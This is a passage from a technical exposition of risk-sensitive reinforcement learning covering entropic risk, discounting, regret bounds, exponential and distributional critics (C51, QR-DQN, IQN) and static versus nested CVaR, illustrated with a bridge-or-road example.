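Dividing by β and rearranging,

E_Q[R] + (1/β) KL(Q‖P) = −(1/β) log E_P[exp(−βR)] + (1/β) KL(Q‖P*)

The last term is never negative and disappears when Q = P*, so the minimum is the entropic measure and P* attains it.

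On the bridge, tilting multiplies the odds of a collapse by exp(12β), because a collapse has a return 12 lower than a safe crossing. At β = 0.5 that factor is about 403, which raises the odds from 1:19 to about 21:1, and the agent acts as if the bridge collapsed with probability 0.955. Under that distribution the mean return is −9.46, and adding the penalty of 5.36 gives −4.10.

The entropic agent thus plans against an adversary who can change the probabilities but is penalized for every change, and a larger β reduces the penalty. In a multi-step task, the adversary moves at every step. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* formulate the average-cost problem as such a game, in which the adversary picks the distribution of the next state. Biswas and Borkar (2023), in *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control*, mention a related connection with H∞ control, which designs controllers to withstand the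 worst disturbances.

CVaR and the asymmetric update also reweight outcomes, but they cap the extra weight on a collapse, however bad it is. The entropic factor grows exponentially with the loss, so a very large loss dominates the value even if it is unlikely. If a collapse gave −10,000, the bridge would be worth about −9,970 at β = 0.1.

The adversary cannot give positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under P, because the penalty would be infinite. Like CVaR, the entropic measure therefore gives no protection against a disaster that is missing from the agent's data.

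### What discounting breaks

With a discount factor γ, the return is R = r + γR′, so exp(−βR) is exp(−βr) times exp(−γβR′). The second factor measures the future with risk parameter γβ instead of β:

Z*_β(s, a) = E[exp(−βr) min_a′ Z*_γβ(s′, a′)]

After t steps, the effective risk aversion is γ^t β, because discounting shrinks later gambles and an agent with exponential utility is nearly risk-neutral towards small ones.

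Suppose an agent with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 chooses between the road and the bridge every day, and the bridge is rebuilt after every collapse. Its effective β is 0.1 on the first day, 0.09 on the second and 0.081 on the third. The agent prefers the road when its effective β is above 0.085 and the bridge when it is below, so the best plan takes the road for two days and the bridge from then on, even though the valley stays the same. If the agent made a new plan each morning with β reset to 0.1, it would take the road every day while always planning to switch to the bridge two days later.

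Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, found that optimal policies for this objective need not be stationary when the horizon is infinite. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, show that the problem can be solved as an ordinary Markov decision process by extending the state space, both for exponential utility and for other certainty equivalents. For exponential utility, the only addition needed is the number of steps taken so far, but the agent must then learn separate values for each step.

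Porteus proposed a different remedy in 1975, which keeps β fixed at every step:

Q(s, a) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−β(r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)))]

This equation has a stationary solution, but it describes a different objective, a nested risk in which the agent's risk aversion does not decline over time. Always taking the road is worth 10 under both objectives. Always taking the bridge is worth about 11.65 if the agent applies the measure to the discounted total, but about 9.02 under Porteus's equation, so which of these stationary policies is better depends on the objective.

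The disagreement has caused confusion in recent work. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, state a theorem that the best policy under Porteus's equation is also the best stationary policy for the discounted total. The daily bridge example contradicts this. Naskar and colleagues, an overlapping group, later wrote that the two criteria can rank stationary policies differently. They also show that if rewards are never negative and every stationary policy eventually ends the episode, the optimal exponential values differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K bounds the expected length of an episode. This bound is small for short episodes with light discounting. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1,000 it is 10, which is too loose to be useful because the exponential values never exceed 1 when rewards are non-negative.

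### Averages that depend on rare samples

An agent that learns from experience has to estimate an average of exponentials, which a few samples can dominate. On the bridge at β = 0.5, a safe crossing contributes 0.37 to the sum and a collapse contributes 148, so the 5 per cent of crossings that end in a collapse account for 95.5 per cent of the average. For large samples, estimating the certainty equivalent takes about ten times as much data as estimating the mean return to the same precision.

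Larger losses make this much worse. Suppose a bridge gives a reward of 2 on a safe crossing and −18 on a collapse, which happens once in 22,000 crossings. The mean reward is almost exactly 2, but at β = 0.5 the certainty equivalent is about 0.61, so the agent should take the road. An agent that crosses 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of never seeing a collapse, and so of never learning that the road is better. In general, a loss of size L affects the choice once its probability reaches about exp(−βL). At that probability the agent needs about exp(βL) trials to encounter the loss, and doubling L squares this number.

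Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret*, proved that no algorithm can avoid an exponential cost. They measure learning by regret, the certainty equivalent of the best policy minus that of the policy the agent used, added up over all episodes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, each of K episodes has H steps, and T = KH is the total number of steps. When K and H are large enough, there are problems on which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least the order of

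((exp(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β|) √(T log T)

The certainty equivalent always lies between 0 and H, so the exponential is not just an effect of scale. The exponential also applies to risk-seeking agents. Fei and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between an agent's sensitivity to aleatoric uncertainty and how quickly it can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

They also gave a form of Q-learning and proved that, with S states and A actions, its regret is at most of the order of λ(|β|H²) √(H⁴SAT), ignoring logarithms, where λ(u) = (exp(3u) − 1)/u. The H² in the exponent makes this bound far larger than the lower bound. With β = 0.1 and H = 20, λ is about 3 × 10⁵⁰. Regret over K episodes never exceeds KH, so the bound is uninformative until the agent has completed more than 10¹⁰⁰ episodes.

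A year later, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the upper bound for Q-learning, once K is large enough, to the order of

((exp(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H)) √(H³SAK)

again ignoring logarithms. In the same example the exponential factor falls to about 3.2. The gain comes from tracking errors in the exponentials, as in the equation for Z, instead of errors in the values. The older proof took a logarithm at every step, and each time the error could grow by a factor of exp(|β|H), which over H steps gives exp(|β|H²). In the exponential equation a single step multiplies the error only by the exponential of that step's reward, and all the rewards together add up to at most H.

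The second change is to the exploration bonus, which raises the estimated value of rarely tried actions. The old bonus was as large near the end of an episode as at the start, even though much less reward remains by then. The new bonus shrinks as the episode nears its end, as well as when an action is tried more often. For a risk-averse agent, the algorithm subtracts the bonus from the estimated exponential, because a smaller exponential means a better return. The agent is therefore optimistic about actions it has rarely tried, even though it is cautious about known risks.

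Learning from existing records avoids those crossings. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) studies an agent that receives a fixed dataset and cannot explore. Its algorithm, ERM-VI-LCB, estimates the transition probabilities from the data, lowers the reward of actions that the data cover poorly, and then solves a nested entropic problem. The algorithm is cautious about known randomness through β and about gaps in the data through the lowered rewards.

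Bahrami and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the amount of data an agent needs, and both grow exponentially with |β|/(1 − γ). At β = 0.1, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies their lower bound by about 200,000, while the data requirement for an agent that maximises the mean grows by a factor of 1,000. These are worst cases, and an agent may need far less data in an environment without rare large losses.

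### Q-learning for the discounted problem

Porteus's equation takes the logarithm of an average, which is awkward to learn from single steps. The logarithm of one sampled exponential is r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′), the ordinary Q-learning target, so averaging these targets gives the risk-neutral values. The agent has to average the exponentials before taking the logarithm.

Thoppe and colleagues do this in two ways. Their first algorithm keeps a fast running average of the exponentials and moves Q slowly towards −1/β times the logarithm of that average. The second works with the exponentials themselves and needs only one estimate, x:

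x(s, a) ← x(s, a) + η [ exp(−βr) (min_a′ x(s′, a′))^γ − x(s, a) ]

The agent recovers Q as −(1/β) log x. Thoppe and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge with probability one to the solution of Porteus's equation. Earlier policy-gradient methods for exponential objectives, including one for language models, lacked such a guarantee.

A small example in the paper shows how strongly a rare disaster affects the equation's values. A safe action gives a reward of 0 and leaves the state unchanged. A risky action gives a reward of 1 but leads with probability 0.01 to a state with a reward of −10 forever, which is worth −100 when γ = 0.9. An agent that maximises the mean return values the risky action at 0.917 and the safe one at 0.826. With the risk parameter θ = γβ set to 0.1, the risky action's value drops to −47.59 and the safe one's is 0. Under the adversarial interpretation, the agent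 acts as if the probability of disaster were above 99 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Naskar and colleagues add a rate of convergence. For both algorithms, the error after n updates shrinks roughly as 1/√n, even when the data come from one continuous run of a fixed policy. One can also choose the learning rate without knowing the problem's hidden constants.

The experiment used a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns with a cliff along the bottom. The penalty was 1 for each step and 30 for a fall. The agent slipped with probability 0.02 in the row next to the cliff, 0.8 in the middle row and 0 in the top row. After 500 episodes of training in each of 10 runs, ordinary Q-learning favoured the short route along the cliff, as did the one-estimate algorithm at θ = 0.0001. At θ = 10, both new algorithms favoured routes further away, and the one-estimate version varied less between runs. A fixed policy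 collected all the data, so the experiment does not show whether a cautious learner falls less often while learning.

The proof gives little assurance for this experiment. It relies on each update shrinking the relative error by some factor on average, but with θ = 10, γ = 0.9 and a largest penalty of 30, that factor differs from 1 by only about exp(−6000). The agents evidently learned much faster than the theorem guarantees. The exponentials are also extreme, with one fall producing a factor of about 10¹⁴⁵.

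### Exponential critics in neural networks

Neural networks handle numbers of this size badly. Granados and Pacheco trained a network to output the exponential directly on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. With a reward of 1 per step and β = 1, a return of 200 becomes exp(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in the number format most neural networks use. The estimates and training gradients almost vanished in risk-averse settings and exploded in risk-seeking settings. The agent learned the task at only one of four settings of β.

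Their algorithm, risk-sensitive exponential actor-critic (rsEAC), has the network output L, the logarithm of the exponential. Training still reduces the squared difference between exp(L) and its target exp(y), whose gradient is proportional to

exp(L) (exp(L) − exp(y)) = exp(L + max(L, y)) f

where f always lies between −1 and 1. Only the first factor can overflow, so rsEAC subtracts a constant from its exponent, based on the current batch of training data, and clips the result. With these changes, the agent learned CartPole at all four settings. However, normalising and clipping can shrink exactly those updates that carry a rare disaster, so the trained critic may be less risk-averse than its β suggests. The practical algorithm also multiplies the next state's L by γ, which gives the same target as the one-estimate algorithm and therefore Porteus's objective, although the theory in the paper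 concerns undiscounted returns.

Granados and Pacheco tested rsEAC on simulated robot tasks with a risky region where the reward is noisy. On an inverted pendulum, the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Over five runs, the risk-averse version avoided the region and the risk-seeking version preferred it, while both earned high returns. An earlier exponential actor-critic, R-AC, learned poor policies in both its risk-averse and risk-seeking versions.

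The harder tasks were Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, simulated bodies that earned reward by moving either left or right. The noise affected only one direction, with a standard deviation of 10 in Swimmer and HalfCheetah and 7 in Ant. Over ten runs per task, rsEAC seldom entered the risky region and outperformed R-AC on all three tasks. Its final performance was similar to that of MVPI, which penalises the variance of rewards, except on Ant, where rsEAC did better.

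These results are good evidence that the stabilised critic trains more reliably than R-AC. They are weaker evidence that it protects against disasters, because the added noise is normally distributed and just as likely to help as to hurt. When the return is normally distributed, the entropic measure is a mean-variance criterion, so experiments with such noise cannot show what the exponential adds beyond mean and variance. A task with a rare large loss, like the bridge, would test that, and would also be the hardest case for the clipping. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their remedies may not stabilise training in every setting and that β needs tuning for each task.

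## How a critic learns a distribution of returns

An exponential critic has the risk parameter β built into its training target, so a designer who wants a different degree of caution must retrain it. A distributional critic estimates the probability of each return, so the designer can compute the mean, CVaR or the entropic measure from the same output.

The critic learns from a version of the Bellman equation without the averages. Write R(s, a) for the random return after action a in state s. Then

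R(s, a) = r + γ R(s′, π(s′))

where the equals sign means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Suppose the agent first has to walk to the bridge, which costs 0.1, and γ is 0.9. A safe crossing then gives −0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7 from the start of the walk, and a collapse gives −0.1 − 0.9 × 10 = −9.1. The probabilities are still 0.95 and 0.05. Discounting has shrunk the distribution towards zero and the cost of the walk has shifted it.

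A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution exactly, so each algorithm needs a format for approximating it. The three best-known formats are fixed bins, fixed quantile levels and sampled quantile levels.

### Fixed bins

*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced C51, an algorithm named after its 51 evenly spaced return values. In the paper's experiments on Atari video games, these values ran from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. For each action, a neural network outputs one probability per value.

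The target for the walk to the bridge contains the returns 1.7 and −9.1, neither of which is on the grid. C51 therefore splits the probability of each return between its two neighbours, with more going to the nearer one. The neighbours of 1.7 are 1.6 and 2.0, so 1.6 gets three quarters of the 0.95 and 2.0 gets one quarter:

| Return on the grid | Probability |
|---|---|
| −9.2 | 0.0375 |
| −8.8 | 0.0125 |
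| 1.6 | 0.7125 |
| 2.0 | 0.2375 |

The projection leaves the mean unchanged at 1.16. Training reduces the cross-entropy −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ, where mᵢ are the projected target probabilities and pᵢ are the network's current ones. For the bridge itself, 95 per cent of the targets put all their probability on 2 and the rest put it all on −10, so the loss is lowest when the network assigns 0.95 to 2 and 0.05 to −10.

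*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the projection preserves the mean only if the grid covers all possible returns. C51 moves any return outside the grid to the nearest end. If a collapse gave −10,000, the critic would record it as −10, and its estimated mean would be 1.4 instead of about −498. A designer therefore has to know the lowest possible return before training starts. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that C51 often needs a new range for each task and usually needs many bins.

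Projection also adds spread that the environment does not have. The road's certain return of 1 lies halfway between 0.8 and 1.2, so the critic gives each value a probability of one half, and the road's CVaR at 0.1 falls from 1 to 0.8. Each projection can increase the variance by as much as 0.04. With γ = 0.99, these increases can build up over a long episode to a standard deviation of about 1.4, even if nothing in the task is random. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that their learned distributions were often close to a bell curve, because the Atari games are deterministic, and they suspected that projection was the cause.

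### Fixed quantile levels

QR-DQN fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) gave the network N outputs θ₁ to θ_N for each action, each with probability 1/N. Output θᵢ estimates the quantile at level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N), the midpoint of the i-th of N equal slices of probability. The outputs can take any value, so the designer doesn't have to choose a range.

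In its simplest form, the update draws one target y, equal to r plus γ times a return sampled from the next state's distribution, and moves every output by

θᵢ ← θᵢ + η (τᵢ − 1[y < θᵢ])

where 1[y < θᵢ] is 1 if the target lies below the output and 0 otherwise. Take N = 32, a learning rate of 0.1 and outputs that start at 0. The lowest output has level 1/64. A safe crossing raises it by 0.1 × 1/64, about 0.0016, and a collapse lowers it by 0.1 × 63/64, about 0.098. Safe crossings are 19 times as common, but the downward step is 63 times as large, so the output drifts down to −10. For the third output, at level 5/64, the downward step is only 11.8 times as large, so it drifts up to 2.

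This update uses only the sign of the surprise, unlike the asymmetric Q-learning update, so a collapse that gave −10,000 would lower the output by the same 0.098.

QR-DQN does not rely on a single sampled target. It compares each of the N outputs with each of the N targets that the next state's outputs provide, and smooths the loss near zero. For a difference u between target and output, this quantile Huber loss is

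|τᵢ − 1[u < 0]| × L(u)

where L(u) is u²/2 if |u| is at most κ, and κ(|u| − κ/2) otherwise. (This κ is a width, not the risk parameter of Mihatsch and Neuneier.) Suppose κ = 1 and the third output is at 1.5. A target of 2 gives u = 0.5 and a loss of 5/64 × 0.125, about 0.01, with an upward push of 0.04. A target of −10 gives u = −11.5 and a loss of 59/64 × 11, about 10.1, with a downward push of 0.92.

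With smoothing, the third output settles at 1.38 instead of 2, because the upward push fades near 2 but the downward push does not.

### Sampled quantile levels

An implicit quantile network, or IQN, takes the level τ as an input and returns the quantile at that level. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains it by drawing random levels between 0 and 1, some for the current estimate and others for the target. Each pair of levels τ and τ′ gives a temporal-difference error

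δ = r + γ R_τ′(s′, a′) − R_τ(s, a)

where R_τ is the network's output at level τ. The loss weights this error as QR-DQN does.

Suppose the agent walks to the bridge, where the critic already has the right distribution. The critic's estimate for the walk at level 0.03 is −5. If the draw for τ′ is 0.4, the next state's quantile is 2, the target is 1.7 and δ is 6.7, which pushes the estimate up with weight 0.03. If the draw is 0.02, the next state's quantile is −10, the target is −9.1 and δ is −4.1, which pushes the estimate down with weight 0.97. Draws below 0.05 occur one time in twenty, but their probability times their weight, 0.05 × 0.97, is more than the 0.95 × 0.03 for the other draws, so on average the estimate moves down towards −9.1.

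Averaging the critic's outputs at quantile levels drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 estimates the mean return. Drawing the levels from 0 to α instead estimates CVaR at α. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a family of risk measures this way, each with its own rule for how often to draw each level. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws levels from the upper end of the range, which suits costs because the highest costs are the worst.

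### Convergence for one policy, instability in the search for the best

The theory's measure of error is the Wasserstein distance. The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average gap between their quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1. The bridge and the road differ by 11 over the lowest 5 per cent of levels and by 1 over the rest, so their distance is 0.05 × 11 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.5.

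For a fixed policy, Bellemare and colleagues prove that each exact update shrinks the largest error over all states and actions by at least a factor of γ. Adding the same reward to two distributions leaves the distance between them unchanged, multiplying both by γ shrinks it by a factor of γ, and mixing over possible next states cannot make it larger than the largest distance among those states. Repeated updates therefore converge to the true distribution from any starting point. This result depends on how distance is measured. For example, discounting turns certain returns of 0 and 1 into certain returns of 0 and γ, but a measure based only on whether probabilities overlap would show no improvement.

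The proof fails when the agent is also looking for the best policy. Bellemare and colleagues give an example with a state where one action returns 0 for certain and another returns 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability. With ε = 0.01, the second action is better on average by 0.01. Suppose the critic's only error is that it estimates both of this action's returns 0.02 too low. The certain 0 then has the higher estimated mean, so the next update copies it to the preceding state, where the correct distribution is 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability. The error in the distribution there is now 1, fifty times the original error, although the error in the mean is only 0.01.

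The mean still converges as quickly as in ordinary Q-learning. If there is only one optimal policy and a finite number of states, the distribution eventually converges too. But if two actions have the same mean, the critic can switch between their distributions forever. This does no harm to an agent that maximises the mean, but it could badly mislead one that uses a risk measure computed from the critic's output. For example, if the road's return were 1.4, the road and the bridge would have the same mean, but their CVaRs at 0.1 would be 1.4 and −4.

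Learning from samples is also difficult because minimizing the Wasserstein distance to each observed return gives the wrong answer. Suppose a critic assigns probability q to −10 and 1 − q to 2. Its distance to the observed return is 12q after a safe crossing and 12(1 − q) after a collapse, so the average over many crossings is 0.6 + 10.8q. This average is smallest at q = 0, so the critic would learn that the bridge never collapses. Quantile regression solves this problem. *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the quantile regression loss has the same minimum as the true 1-Wasserstein distance and that the loss's sample gradients are unbiased.

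C51 also learns correctly from samples on the bridge, but *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the theory published with it did not explain its projection or guarantee its behaviour with sampled data. Dabney and colleagues prove that QR-DQN's update for a fixed policy still converges when the critic keeps only N quantiles. They also tested it with 32 quantiles on a windy grid, where over 10,000 episodes the learned distribution approached the one measured from 1,000 separate runs. However, the update converges to the best approximation that N quantiles allow at each step, not to the true distribution.

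### How many quantiles it takes to see a collapse

A critic with 8 quantiles has its lowest level at 1/16, or 0.0625. The bridge collapses with probability 0.05, which is below that level, so no output represents a collapse. With the plain quantile loss, every output converges to 2, and the learned distribution shows no risk on the bridge, however much data the critic is trained on.

| Critic | Probability of −10 or worse | Mean | CVaR at 0.1 |
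|---|---|---|---|
| 8 quantiles | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 32 quantiles | 0.0625 | 1.25 | −5.50 |
| 200 quantiles | 0.05 | 1.40 | −4.00 |
| 51 bins from −10 to 10 | 0.05 | 1.40 | −4.00 |
| Gaussian | about 0.000006 | 1.40 | −3.19 |
| True distribution | 0.05 | 1.40 | −4.00 |

With 32 quantiles, two outputs sit at −10, which slightly overstates the probability of the collapse. In the table, the tail is exactly one tenth of the probability, or 3.2 outputs, but programs usually average a whole number of outputs. *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (Millard, Alm and colleagues, 2026) rounds down, which here means averaging the lowest three and gives −6. Averaging the lowest four happens to give the right answer, −4, because the error from using too wide a tail (12.5 per cent) cancels the error from making the collapse too likely.

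Small errors in the learned probabilities can cause large errors in tail risk measures. In *Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a bound in which an error of e in the cumulative probabilities changes CVaR at level α by at most He/α, where H is the range of possible returns. In the bridge example, the error equals this bound. The range is 12 and the 8-quantile critic is wrong by 0.05, so the bound at α = 0.1 is 12 × 0.05/0.1 = 6, which is the gap between the CVaR values of 2 and −4. The factor multiplying e is H/α = 120 in this example. For the entropic measure, the corresponding factor is (exp(βH) − 1)/β, or about 805 at β = 0.5.

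In general, a critic with N quantiles misses any group of worst outcomes with a total probability below 1/(2N). Dabney and colleagues used 200 quantiles on Atari, so their limit would be one in 400. Suppose a bridge collapses once in 500 crossings, and a safe crossing returns 2 while a collapse returns −10,000. The true mean return is about −18, but all 200 outputs converge to 2. Their average is also 2, so even an agent that maximizes only the estimated mean would cross.

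The omission can also grow over several steps. Suppose the agent crosses ten bridges in a row, without discounting, and continues even after a collapse. A critic with 8 quantiles learns that the last crossing is worth 2 with certainty. For the crossing before it, the target is 4 with probability 0.95 and −8 with probability 0.05, and again none of the quantiles is low enough to capture the collapse. Repeated back to the first crossing, this process leads the critic to value the whole trip at 20 with certainty. The true mean is 14, and the chance of at least one collapse is 40 per cent.

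IQN has no lowest level, so it avoids this limit. When it estimates CVaR at 0.1, half of the levels it draws are below 0.05. It still has to learn the jump from −10 to 2 at 0.05, and only one in twenty training draws falls below that level.

A Gaussian critic, such as the one Tang and colleagues trained to output a mean and a variance, can get both right and still miss the failure. For the bridge, it gives a bell curve centred on 1.4 with a standard deviation of 2.6. About 41 per cent of that curve lies above 2, the bridge's highest possible return, and almost none of it reaches −10. The curve's CVaR at 0.05 is −3.99, compared with a true value of −10. The critic also cannot distinguish the bridge from its harmless mirror image, which has the same mean and variance. Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, remark that assuming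 a Gaussian may undermine the advantages of learning a distribution. The assumption is more reasonable when the return is the sum of many independent gambles of similar size.

A critic with enough outputs to represent the failure can still stop representing it if the designer averages that critic with others. Millard and colleagues study agents that learn in different environments and regularly average their critics' weights, which blurs separate peaks in the return distribution and weakens its tails. If one critic's lowest quantile is −10 and another's is 2, their average is −4, a return that never occurs on the bridge.

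### What the spread leaves out

Bellemare et al. and Dabney et al. both stress that the learned distribution describes aleatoric uncertainty, not epistemic uncertainty. The loss fits the critic to observed returns, and there are none for an action the agent has never tried. The critic's outputs for such an action depend on the network's initial weights and what it has learned about other actions, so they may be far apart or all the same.

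The early spread can be meaningless even for an action that the agent has tried. The earlier critic has 32 quantiles, a learning rate of 0.1 and outputs that start at 0. After ten safe crossings, its lowest output has risen to about 0.016 and its highest to 0.98. Outputs for higher quantiles rise faster, so the critic shows a wide range of returns even though every crossing had a return of exactly 2. If no collapse occurred for another 1,300 crossings, all the outputs would reach 2 and the spread would vanish, although the bridge could still collapse.

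The tail is also slow to learn. If the lowest output starts at 2 and collapses begin to occur at their true rate of one in twenty, the output takes about 3,500 crossings, including some 175 collapses, to reach −10. The second output needs about 38,000 crossings because its level, 3/64, is so close to the collapse rate of 0.05 that its upward and downward pushes almost cancel. These figures depend on the learning rate, and a neural network may move faster or slower. A low CVaR can therefore reflect incomplete training, and a high one can mean that the agent has not yet encountered enough failures.

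### Benefits for agents that maximise the mean

Distributional critics first became popular for their high scores rather than for reducing risk. C51 and QR-DQN both choose the action with the highest mean return, and in 2017 they outperformed earlier agents on 57 Atari games. With human performance as 100 per cent, the median score was 79 per cent for the ordinary deep Q-network, 178 per cent for C51 and 211 per cent for the better version of QR-DQN. Mean scores were less reliable. Bellemare and colleagues first reported 1,010 per cent for C51 but later corrected this to 701 per cent because they had let episodes of one game, Atlantis, run too long.

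Suppose an agent uses only the mean of the distribution, and a table stores the bin probabilities. Each update moves these probabilities a fraction η of the way towards the projected target. The projection preserves the mean, so the stored mean follows the ordinary Q-learning update exactly, and the agent makes the same choices as a Q-learner. Any benefit from learning the distribution must therefore come from approximation. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that predicting many probabilities may give the network more to learn from, and that gradual changes to a distribution may dampen the instability that arises when the preferred action keeps switching.

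They also suggest that the loss is easier to minimise. In C51, the gradient at each of the network's final outputs is its current probability minus its target probability, which always lies between −1 and 1. The gradient of a squared error grows with the error, so a rare large error can disrupt training. Deep Q-networks limit this by clipping the error, which Dabney and colleagues note is equivalent to using a Huber loss with κ = 1. But clipping distorts the estimated mean, whereas C51 keeps the gradient small and still gets the mean right. On the bridge, the error from a collapse is clipped to −1, and the estimate settles at about 1.95 instead of 1.4.

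Another argument for learning the whole distribution is statistical. Chen and colleagues cite work on small-loss bounds for distributional reinforcement learning, guarantees that are stronger when the best policy has a low expected cost. If a cost lies between 0 and 1 and has mean c, its variance is at most c(1 − c). At c = 0.01, estimating the mean to a given precision therefore takes about 1/25 as many samples as in the worst case. A critic that fits the whole distribution can benefit from this lower variance without knowing c in advance.

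Learning a distribution does not always help. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) proves that a distributional method converges when the critic is a linear function of fixed features and the policy does not change, but the method's performance bound is worse than that of a method that learns only the mean. This suggests that the extra predictions may have a drawback, though it does not show that the method performs worse in practice. Distributional critics also don't remove the overestimation that comes from choosing the action with the highest estimate, and Dabney and colleagues expected QR-DQN to overestimate values much as the ordinary deep Q-network does. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) addresses this by discarding the highest quantiles from a group of critics.

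In continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the torque on a joint, Singh and colleagues report that two distributional actor-critics, D4PG and SDPG, performed much better than their non-distributional counterpart, DDPG. D4PG also collects data with many parallel workers, so its advantage does not come from the critic alone. More recently, Millard and colleagues found that, on a simulated highway with continuous control, agents sharing distributional critics had lower accident rates than agents that shared ordinary critics or did not share. However, their method also adds a CVaR term to the policy's objective and limits how far averaging can change each critic, so the result does not show how much a distributional critic would help an agent that maximises only the mean.

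## What an agent optimises when it acts on CVaR

The easiest way to make an agent with a distributional critic cautious is to leave the critic unchanged and have the agent take the action with the highest CVaR instead of the highest mean. The paper that introduced implicit quantile networks proposed this rule, and many later methods use it. The rule works as intended on the one-step bridge. Over several steps it can fail to maximise CVaR, because the action with the highest CVaR for the rest of the episode may not give the highest CVaR for the whole episode.

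### Static and nested CVaR

Static CVaR is the CVaR of the total return from the start of the episode. Nested CVaR is the solution D of a Bellman equation with CVaR in place of the average:

D(s, a) = CVaR_α(r + γ max_a′ D(s′, a′))

As in ordinary Q-learning, each exact update multiplies the error by at most γ, and there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. But Lim and Malik point out that the resulting value is hard to interpret and can be too cautious or too optimistic about the total return.

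Like the asymmetric update, nested CVaR is too cautious about the earlier sequence of 100 bridge crossings. At α = 0.4, one crossing has a CVaR of 0.5, so 100 crossings have a nested value of 50, half that of the road. The static CVaR of the same 100 crossings is about 114. In the reweighting view, nested CVaR multiplies the probability of a collapse by 2.5 at every crossing, whereas static CVaR can multiply the probability of a whole sequence of outcomes by at most 2.5.

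The opposite error occurs when success requires several things to go right. Suppose a task pays 1 if two attempts in a row succeed, each with probability 0.7, and nothing otherwise. It pays nothing in 51 per cent of episodes, so its static CVaR at 0.5 is 0. Nested CVaR doubles the probability of failure at each attempt, from 0.3 to 0.6, which gives a value of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. An agent that maximises nested CVaR would therefore choose this task over a certain payoff of 0.1.

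### Why past rewards matter

Static CVaR has a different complication, which is that the best action can depend on what the agent has already earned. Suppose a coin flip pays the agent 0 or 1 before it reaches the valley, and α is again 0.4. The agent has four possible plans:

| After a payment of 0 | After a payment of 1 | Static CVaR at 0.4 | Probability of a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Road | 1.00 | 0 |
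| Bridge | Road | 1.25 | 0.025 |
| Road | Bridge | 0.38 | 0.025 |
| Bridge | Bridge | 0.56 | 0.05 |

Under the best plan, the agent takes the bridge only after a payment of 0. If the agent always takes the road, the worst 40 per cent of episodes all start with a payment of 0 and end with a total of 1. Taking the bridge in those episodes raises most of the totals to 2, but the bridge collapses in one episode out of 40. The average of the worst 40 per cent still rises from 1 to 1.25.

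The valley is the same state after either payment, so a policy that depends only on the current state cannot carry out this plan. An agent that recalculates CVaR on arrival will not carry it out either. From the edge of the valley, the road has a CVaR of 1 and the bridge 0.5, so the agent takes the road even after a payment of 0. This conflict between the initial plan and the later choice is called time inconsistency.

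### A choice that costs 0.54

The usual rule can fail even when the best static policy needs no memory. In an example from Lim and Malik, the first step has probability 1 − p of giving a reward of 1 and ending the episode. Otherwise it gives no reward, and the agent must choose between a certain reward of ε and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p.

With p = 0.3, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.2, the gamble gives 0 with probability 0.3. This is more than α, so the gamble's CVaR is 0 and the usual rule picks the certain 0.01. Measured from the start of the episode, the return is then 0.01 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, so its static CVaR is 0.01. If the agent always picks the gamble instead, the return is 0 only when both steps go wrong, which has probability 0.09. The worst fifth of episodes then includes returns of 0 with probability 0.09 and returns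 of 1 with probability 0.11, so the static CVaR is 0.11/0.2 = 0.55.

In this example the usual rule finds the best nested policy. It no longer does when Lim and Malik move the choice to the start, where the agent chooses between a certain 0.01 and the whole two-step gamble. The gamble's nested value is 0, because CVaR is applied first to the second step, which gives 0, and then to the first step, which has a 30 per cent chance of yielding that 0. The best nested policy is therefore to take 0.01. Under the usual rule the agent takes the gamble, because the full distribution of the remaining return has a CVaR of 0.55.

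From these examples, Lim and Malik conclude that the usual rule in general converges to neither the static nor the nested optimum, even when the optimal policy depends only on the current state.

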